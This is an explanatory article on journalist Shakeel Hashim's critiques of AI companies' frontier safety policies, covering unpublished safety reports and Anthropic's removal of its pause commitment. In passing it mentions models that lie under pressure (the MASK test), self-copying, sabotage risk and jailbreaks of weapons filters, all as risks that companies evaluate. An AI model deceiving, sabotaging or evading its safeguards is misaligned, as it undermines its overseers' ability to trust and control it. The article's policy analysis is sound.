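# Shakeel Hashim's critiques of AI companies' safety policies

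## Hashim, Transformer and the policies he examines

Shakeel Hashim is a journalist in London who edits Transformer, a publication about the politics of advanced AI. Since early 2025 he has written articles comparing what leading AI companies promise about safety with what they then do, mainly Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Some of the promises are in the companies' own policies for handling dangerous capabilities in their models. Others are pledges that groups of companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024. Before January 2026, no American law specifically required any of the five to keep its promises.

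Hashim was previously a journalist and editor at the Economist, Protocol and Finimize, and head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism, according to Transformer's staff page. He launched Transformer in 2024 as a mostly one-person weekly newsletter, and in September 2025 it announced a team of reporters and an opinion section. "Google breaks its promises", from 28 March 2025, carries his byline in the archive of Transformer's *Weekly Briefing*, but colleagues now write much of what appears there.

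Transformer's publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit whose leadership team includes Hashim. Most of Transformer's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Tarbell also receives money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Hashim disclosed this in September 2025, in a signed item in Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*. For the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies from A to F. Anthropic got the highest grade, and xAI was one of three that failed.

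Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) gives funders no say in which stories run or how reporters frame them. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and anyone they criticise must get a chance to respond before publication. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* scrutinised the backers of a separate Tarbell programme that places fellows in newsrooms. Tarbell's director responded that it keeps "strict editorial independence" from donors.

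Anyone can check whether Google had published a given report by a given date, so Transformer's funding has little bearing on such claims. The funding matters more for the choice of subject, since Transformer's funders already think that advanced AI may be very dangerous. Where the Institute's grades agree with Hashim's verdicts, the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the Institute and Transformer shared no funding.

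### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a company's published account of which AI capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" models are the most capable of the day. Each policy requires the company to have certain protections in place before it goes further with a model that can do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI's rule for biology is one example.

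OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with three areas of concern: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other policies cover a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, or even one that harms a vulnerable user.

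Then it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger protections. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what that person could have managed with the tools of 2021, so repeating a textbook does not count. Critical covers much worse cases, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat. Similarly, the lowest weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential.

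Somebody has to decide what "meaningful" and "significantly" amount to, because neither word specifies a number. The Future of Life Institute lists the lack of quantitative thresholds among the weaknesses of these policies.

That problem affects how companies test their models. They cannot ask a hundred novices to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so they instead rely on question sets about laboratory work, experts who probe the model for dangerous answers, and trials that compare people working with and without it. A high score on a question set is some evidence that a novice would get real help, but a novice also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, so interpreting the results takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a similar difficulty with a different threshold, for models that can automate AI research. It concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus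 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If the model does reach High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Safeguards limit harm from a model without necessarily making it less capable. For its comparable threshold, Anthropic lists classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers for weapons content), exemptions for trusted users who need that content, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). Anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a hard case for any such policy for the same reason, and because their maker cannot monitor how people use them or take them back.

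Next, the company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can override it, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgment on risk. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve it.

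The last step is reporting. A system card (Google's term is "model card") accompanies a model's release and describes the safety tests and their results. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also called for a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models together. For outsiders, the system card is usually the main evidence that the earlier steps took place, which is why Hashim put so much emphasis on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 without one.

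In *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave a model a Critical rating for the first time, in cybersecurity. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating required stronger safeguards.

### Five policies and their versions

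Anthropic published the first of the five policies, and OpenAI followed three months later with a version that it labelled a beta.

| Company | Policy | First published | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | 19 September 2023 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Version 2, 15 April 2025; OpenAI began a rewrite in 2026 |
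| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Updated by June 2026; now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Fuller framework by June 2026, with provisions on loss of control |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft | Updated by June 2026 |

The June 2026 entries are based on findings from the Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence on June 3. It found that all five companies had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

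Anthropic has issued nine versions of the RSP, five of them in 2026, while OpenAI has issued two versions of its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the second version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, and OpenAI still linked to that version when it rated Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

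A revision may tighten or loosen a policy, and the version number doesn't show which. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's RSP gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to a completely unredacted copy of the report. Now only a group of at least 200 is, and the rest get a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic lists both changes in the policy's changelog and commits to recording every amendment there, which makes the RSP easier to check than a policy whose owner replaces the text without listing the changes.

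In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP made a much bigger change than the other revisions by ending the company's commitment to pause. Under the original RSP, as GovAI, an AI governance research centre, describes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic sorted capabilities into levels, attached protections to each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Nine months after ending that commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

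### Promises to governments, and a law

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect model weights, and to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limits and risks to society. The reporting commitment applied only to models more powerful than the best at the time, and it set no deadline. The lack of a deadline has mattered a good deal, because a company that hasn't published a report can always say it is still coming.

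xAI, which Elon Musk had unveiled only days earlier, was not among the seven. It did join the second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including all five in the table. Each undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which explains why Meta and xAI brought theirs out that month. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks under those thresholds. On paper, then, a pause commitment was at that point common to the industry.

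Neither set of commitments came with a regulator or a penalty. Governments still use commitments of this kind, such as the newer White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the accord advocates steps similar to his own proposal to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's.

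California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, drew on AI companies' own safety frameworks, according to GovAI. Anthropic backed the bill. When Transformer asked the other frontier developers in September 2025 whether they would do the same, none did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The White House commitments had no such deadline. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation,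 a small sum for companies of this size. The larger change is that a company now breaks the law if it violates its own published framework, which was previously a matter of reputation. Companies and their critics have since disputed what compliance involves.

California's SB 53 leaves most of a safety framework's content to the developer, who may weaken it as long as the new text and the reasons for the change are published within 30 days. The framework that counts under the law can also be separate from the company's best-known safety policy. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes the RSP as voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with the California law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond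 what the law requires. A company could apparently break a promise that appears only in its voluntary document without violating the law's framework requirements.

Hashim's criticism is therefore still relevant. It concerns three questions: whether the company published the information it promised, whether it rewrote the promise when it became inconvenient, and who outside the company checks that the promise was kept. A company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it can publish every report on time under a policy it has just weakened, or follow a strict policy that nobody outside the company can check.

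## Safety reports that were promised and not published

In July 2024, a year after the first companies made their commitments to the White House, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the companies' adherence "patchy". Hashim probably did not write the article. It discloses that the author's partner works at Google DeepMind, and Lynette Bye, who has written for Transformer, makes the same disclosure on her website, *AI Journalist*.

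The main example was bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws. The companies had promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in their AI systems, including unsafe behaviour. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bounty programmes, but these excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The wording of the commitment was so loose that almost any programme would satisfy it. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that even a programme with many exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

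Other commitments were more specific. For instance, the companies had agreed to pay significant attention in their testing to whether models could copy themselves, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which a model might need to copy itself. The promise to publish safety reports was also fairly specific, and Hashim cited it when he criticized Google the following year.

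### Hashim's case against Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Three days later, in the Transformer article "Google breaks its promises", Hashim called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

In 2023, Google promised to report on significant new models that beat the industry's best. Each report had to include tests for dangerous capabilities, where Google could responsibly disclose them, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Hashim concluded that the promise clearly applied to the new model because Google was advertising state-of-the-art results on many benchmarks. But Google had not published a report, and it had not mentioned safety in its announcement. Google DeepMind had not responded to Hashim's request for comment by the time he published.

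Hashim thought the broken promise was bad in itself, but he worried more about its consequences. Without a report, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or whether the model was safe to release. Hashim pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than those models, it might be able to help too, and the public had no way of finding out. Hashim argued that transparency is the only way to enforce good practice when companies regulate themselves.

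He conceded that Google was not alone. OpenAI had initially released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, without a system card, although it gave Hashim some information about its safety testing when he asked. He still considered Gemini 2.5 Pro the most significant release he could think of with no safety information. He concluded that governments would have to regulate, because nothing else would get companies to behave responsibly.

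### Google's reply and the missing deadline

Google published its safety results in stages. On 2 April it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and its six pages contained little about safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. TIME reported that Google had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

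Google took about a month to answer Hashim's question about testing, and outsiders had only Google's word for the answer. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, went further than Hashim. He thought the first card's lack of key results, such as those from adversarial testing, suggested that Google had released the model before finishing its tests. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he also acknowledged that Google might instead have finished the tests and held back the results until the full release. Google maintained that it tested the model before releasing it, and nothing public contradicts this.

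Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Part of its defence was that the release was "experimental". In early April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said Google was letting people try the model in a limited way and would publish a model card when the finished version came out. By mid-April Google was calling the model a "preview". But a few days before Doshi's explanation, Google had made the model available to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. That is a public release in any ordinary sense. If the label were enough to postpone a report, a company could delay reporting indefinitely by keeping the label.

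A better defence is that the 2023 promise set no deadline. Read literally, the promise allows a card to arrive after 22 days, and three days after the release was too early to call it broken. But that reading makes the promise nearly useless, since people need the information when they start using the model. Hashim's charge therefore fits the purpose of the commitment better than its wording. It also fits OpenAI about as well as Google, since OpenAI too took 22 days to publish its report on Deep Research.

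OpenAI soon found another way to avoid publishing a safety report. It said GPT-4.1, released that April, was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Google could hardly have made that argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had advertised as the best model available.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes their complaints, including one about outside testing, a subject Hashim had not raised. In Seoul, companies had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google didn't answer. Its document of 28 April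 mentioned external testers without naming them.

Google did not tell TIME until August that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and with outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. AISI got access only after the release, a detail Google omitted when it said its models undergo checks by AISI. Google avoided a direct question for nearly five months, which is arguably stronger evidence of a broken promise than a late model card.

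The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Those changes would have ruled out both of Google's defences. A release-day deadline might lead companies to rush their tests, but a deadline set a few weeks after release would still let outsiders tell when a report was late.

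Stein-Perlman thought the letter was aimed at the wrong company. He considered Google at worst the third-best company at publishing evaluation results, and Meta and xAI far worse. He also argued that most of the risk comes from models companies use internally, so public release is a bad time to ask for information. After others pointed him to the details of the Seoul commitments, he agreed that Google had not fully complied, but said he perhaps didn't care much about those particular promises.

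### xAI and Meta

Hashim criticized xAI in July 2025, a week after it released Grok 4 with no safety information. The criticism appeared in Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, which was mainly about ChatGPT Agent. By then, safety testers had found that Grok 4 would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents, tabun and VX.

xAI had promised less than Google, having signed only the Seoul commitments. There it had agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Hashim's complaint didn't rest on that promise. He used Grok 4 to show what can happen when safety depends on the goodwill of each company.

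In the same article, Hashim reported a response from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. Hendrycks said xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, so readers had to take his word for it, much as they had with Google in early April. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for extra safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but a system card would normally include all of that information.

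xAI published its first model card in August 2025, together with a new version of its Risk Management Framework. The February draft had promised an update within three months, and it took six. Accounts of Grok 4 itself conflict, because TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had released no safety report for it.

In the August framework, xAI (2025) wrote that it "may publish" several kinds of information, including benchmark results for major new releases, which does not oblige it to publish any. The framework does contain numerical thresholds, which the Future of Life Institute has found missing from policies of this kind. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to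 lie.

In his response, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The threshold for biology and chemistry is more relevant, but it measures only how often the model's refusals fail, not how much a malicious user would gain when they do.

Hashim does not appear to have published a close reading of this kind for xAI or Meta. He criticises their conduct more than their documents. In the July article, he objected that many companies, including Meta "for the moment at least", kept releasing powerful open-weight models, which he called impossible to make safe. He added the qualification because Meta's researchers had reportedly discussed dropping an open model in favour of a closed one.

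Nobody can rely on the safeguards of an open-weight model, so its danger depends on what it can do without them. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon poses little risk of that kind, however openly its maker shares it. Mistral, a French company that also releases open-weight models, defended the practice in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, arguing that its customers can build in the controls they need. That is reasonable for customers who want controls, but it doesn't address Hashim's concern about people who don't want them.

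In February 2025, Meta acknowledged in its first policy that some models may be too dangerous to release, and the Center for AI Policy welcomed this in *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025). Two months later, safety experts criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under its current, more demanding policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises a "preparedness report" for each frontier release, open or closed, and an update if it later opens up a closed model. It typically assesses a model before adding safeguards, which is the right approach if users will be able to remove them. But Meta has promised the reports only "in a timely manner", so outsiders would again struggle to prove that one was late.

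### How the companies score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies more systematically than Hashim, who chose his examples. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. A company got no point for a question where no evidence was found. The average score was 53%. xAI is not among the 16 because it never signed.

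| Company | All commitments | Public reporting | Reporting points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 71% | Limitations; appropriate uses |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | None |
| Google | 77% | 86% | Results of adversarial testing |
| Meta | 67% | 71% | Societal risks; results of adversarial testing |

Only Anthropic did better than Google on public reporting, so Google had a good record three months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The one point it missed was for adversarial testing, which was also among the gaps that Bankston found in the April card. The scores can't show whether Hashim was right about Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because the evidence ends too early. Wang and colleagues also checked only whether a report existed on the cut-off date, not how long after the model it had come out, so Google would have lost no points for being three weeks late.

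The scorers also found the commitments vague, as Stein-Perlman had. Two of them scored each company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, largely because of this ambiguity. They gave credit for fairly minimal steps. OpenAI got full marks for its bounties, although Transformer had reported in July 2024 that its bounty programme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the programme before the scoring.

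In July 2025 Hashim cited new studies from two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, which found that all the leading companies managed risk unacceptably. He added that xAI might be the worst offender. The Institute's July 2026 grades are consistent with his view of xAI, at least among the five companies he mainly covers. Axios reported that Anthropic received a C+ and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and failed.

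The reviewers relied largely on public information and a survey. xAI did not answer the survey, so its grade may reflect the missing answers as much as its safety work. The panel also included several prominent researchers who were already very worried about advanced AI.

Wang and colleagues suggest a milder remedy than Hashim's. They want future commitments to specify what counts as compliance and to require companies to report regularly on what they have done. Anthropic earned full marks for reporting without a law requiring it to report, so Hashim probably went too far in concluding that only regulation could work. His case is stronger for xAI, which missed its own deadline for updating its policy and released Grok 4 without a report. On 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new framework, which it described as complying with that law. SB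 53 requires a report by the time of release, so a company can no longer argue that a report published three weeks after release is on time if the law covers the model.

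## Promises that were rewritten

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0, which dropped the general promise to pause if the company could not make its models safe. Hashim criticised the change three days later in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic was then in the news for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful uses". Hashim admired the refusal but thought it had drawn attention away from the policy change.

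### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. If a model needed the ASL-3 standard and Anthropic did not have it ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any new model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps rarely, if ever.

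A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. According to GovAI, the first RSP allowed something like this only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version.

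Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split the company's old commitments into two lists: what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The split matters most for the more dangerous capabilities.

| What the model can do | Version 2.2 required | Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to |
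|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Help expert teams make far worse weapons | Probably ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined | ASL-3 protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
| Replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security, and a written case that risks from models with harmful goals are acceptable | Nothing, because this threshold is gone |
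| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and a similar written case | Security research, monitoring of its own AI development, tests of models' behaviour, and an externally reviewed Risk Report |

ASL-4 security would have protected model weights against theft by states. Anthropic now only recommends roughly that level of protection to the industry. It did not weaken any existing safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals lowered theirs, but now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

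The promise about a lead is what remains of the pause commitment. It applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A similar promise applies if every competitor with such a model can show that its model is safe. Hashim summarised the first promise as Anthropic holding itself to its original commitments if it is well ahead. That is slightly generous, because the old policy also covered less capable models and set specific standards for each threshold.

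In exchange, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals for the company's safety work. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress toward them. The Risk Reports go further than system cards by estimating overall risk and explaining why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. They also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

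### Anthropic's case

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful companies determine how fast development goes, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

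Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, told Hashim that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this "hasn't materialized as of yet". He thought Anthropic would lose any real credibility to talk about the risks if it stopped training frontier models while others went ahead. This seems right about some research, which requires access to the most capable models. It is less clear that a company would lose its audience by giving up revenue for safety. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act.

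Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea of such policies and led the rewrite, made another argument, which depends less on rivals. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to halt, so the people assessing the model had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. He thought the old commitments created this pressure for little gain in safety. He also thought that goals beyond the company's reach motivated people less than ambitious ones it could meet, much as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record.

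Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic gave a hesitant verdict on whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold, which fits Hashim's account. Crossing it would mainly have obliged the company to write a case about the risk of models pursuing harmful goals, and it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. The expensive requirement, security against theft by states, applied at the next threshold, so there is reason to doubt the cynical reading that Anthropic removed the lower one because its models were about to cross it.

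### Hashim's objection

Hashim accepted Anthropic's logic on its own terms. If OpenAI is willing to release something dangerous, he wrote, Anthropic isn't making things worse by releasing its own model. But he objected that the original RSP had stood for a principle he thought every developer should follow, "we will not build what we cannot confidently make safe", and he declared that principle dead.

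He also accused Anthropic of playing word games by repeatedly writing that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone. Hashim thought "will not" was more accurate, and he is right about the central passage. Nothing prevented Anthropic from making a unilateral commitment, since it had made one in 2023 and kept it in its policy for more than two years. But "cannot" is fair in other places. Anthropic also wrote that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will hold against attackers who keep adapting, and no company could honestly guarantee that.

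Hashim could have added that Anthropic made much the same promise to governments in Seoul in 2024. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic said the policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments. Under version 3.0, it may go ahead with a model it considers very risky if it explains why and, in some cases, gets approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise.

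Hashim concluded that voluntary commitments "simply won't work". He argued that if the company that seems most committed to safety admits it can't be trusted to hold back, there is little hope for the rest. This is persuasive about promises to pause, which require a company to give up money and its position while its rivals continue. But even there, the evidence is less direct than it looks, because Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and nobody knows which it would have done.

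The conclusion is too strong for promises that are easier to keep. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, and Wang and colleagues found that it had a perfect record on public reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher than Hashim about the broken promise, but he credits the old RSP with somewhat strengthening Anthropic's safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. GovAI counts 11 other companies that followed Anthropic's example, and considers their frameworks a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

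Hashim argued that voluntary pause commitments were meant to build political support for a minimum safety standard that governments would impose on every company, and that this had not happened. The laws partly address his complaint, but SB 53 mostly makes companies follow frameworks they write themselves, and it doesn't require those frameworks to include a pause. His complaint therefore still holds for the promise he cared about most. He hoped that the failure of such promises would at least strengthen the case for rules that companies can't discard so easily. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency, and by July the Future of Life Institute was finding weaker pledges across the industry.

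### Was the old policy a promise?

Karnofsky replied to critics that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP. Version 2.2 supports him. It allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes, which the board could approve after consulting the Trust. Karnofsky regarded the first RSP as an early attempt that the company would learn from, and he wanted people to judge each revision on its merits.

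Many people had understood it differently. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models against state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz, who quotes the comment, adds that Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, who had always described a weaker commitment.

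Habryka's account of private conversations is hard to check, but some evidence is public. When a critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. He quoted the original text, in which Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only meant that the RSP made clear where the lines were, and had never claimed they couldn't move.

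Both sides describe the policy accurately. Anthropic reserved the right to change it, but the company and its staff also presented it as a commitment, which helped win over people who worried about the company's work. A promise that one party can rewrite at will has value only if rewriting it has consequences for that party. Anthropic did lose trust, though only after people had relied on the promise for more than two years.

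Habryka thought the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz's view is similar. He thinks that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and he thanked Anthropic for the warning. But he argues that the broken promise makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other, as any joint slowdown would require. He also points out that the old exception applied when a rival was about to go first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, but argued that the new commitments still mattered because outsiders could verify more of them.

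The two researchers who assessed the change for GovAI disliked it at first but came round to it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They saw three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception when needed, or drop it openly. They preferred dropping it openly because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models. These promises would have put little burden on the company, and the risk of falling behind competitors doesn't explain why it left them out.

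### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to let itself adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The same revision dropped persuasion from the list of capabilities that the framework tracks. Hashim was on leave when OpenAI published the revision, and his article on Anthropic does not discuss it.

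The exception resembles the one in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI's conditions are somewhat tighter because Anthropic had not promised to stay ahead of the rival. The main difference came in February 2026. OpenAI kept its rule that a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, with an exception for competition, while Anthropic gave competition as its reason for having no such rule for the most dangerous capabilities. On paper, Anthropic, which Hashim considered ostensibly the company most committed to safety, then had a weaker commitment to hold back than OpenAI did. This comparison doesn't show how firmly OpenAI applies its rule, since OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

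### Version 3 in practice

Anthropic has revised version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) four times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause even where the RSP didn't require it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

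The company had also completed two of its Roadmap goals by April, including the launch of ambitious security research projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished a third on 6 October, almost three months early. This goal was to build an internal method that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results, although Anthropic chose the goals and judged the outcome.

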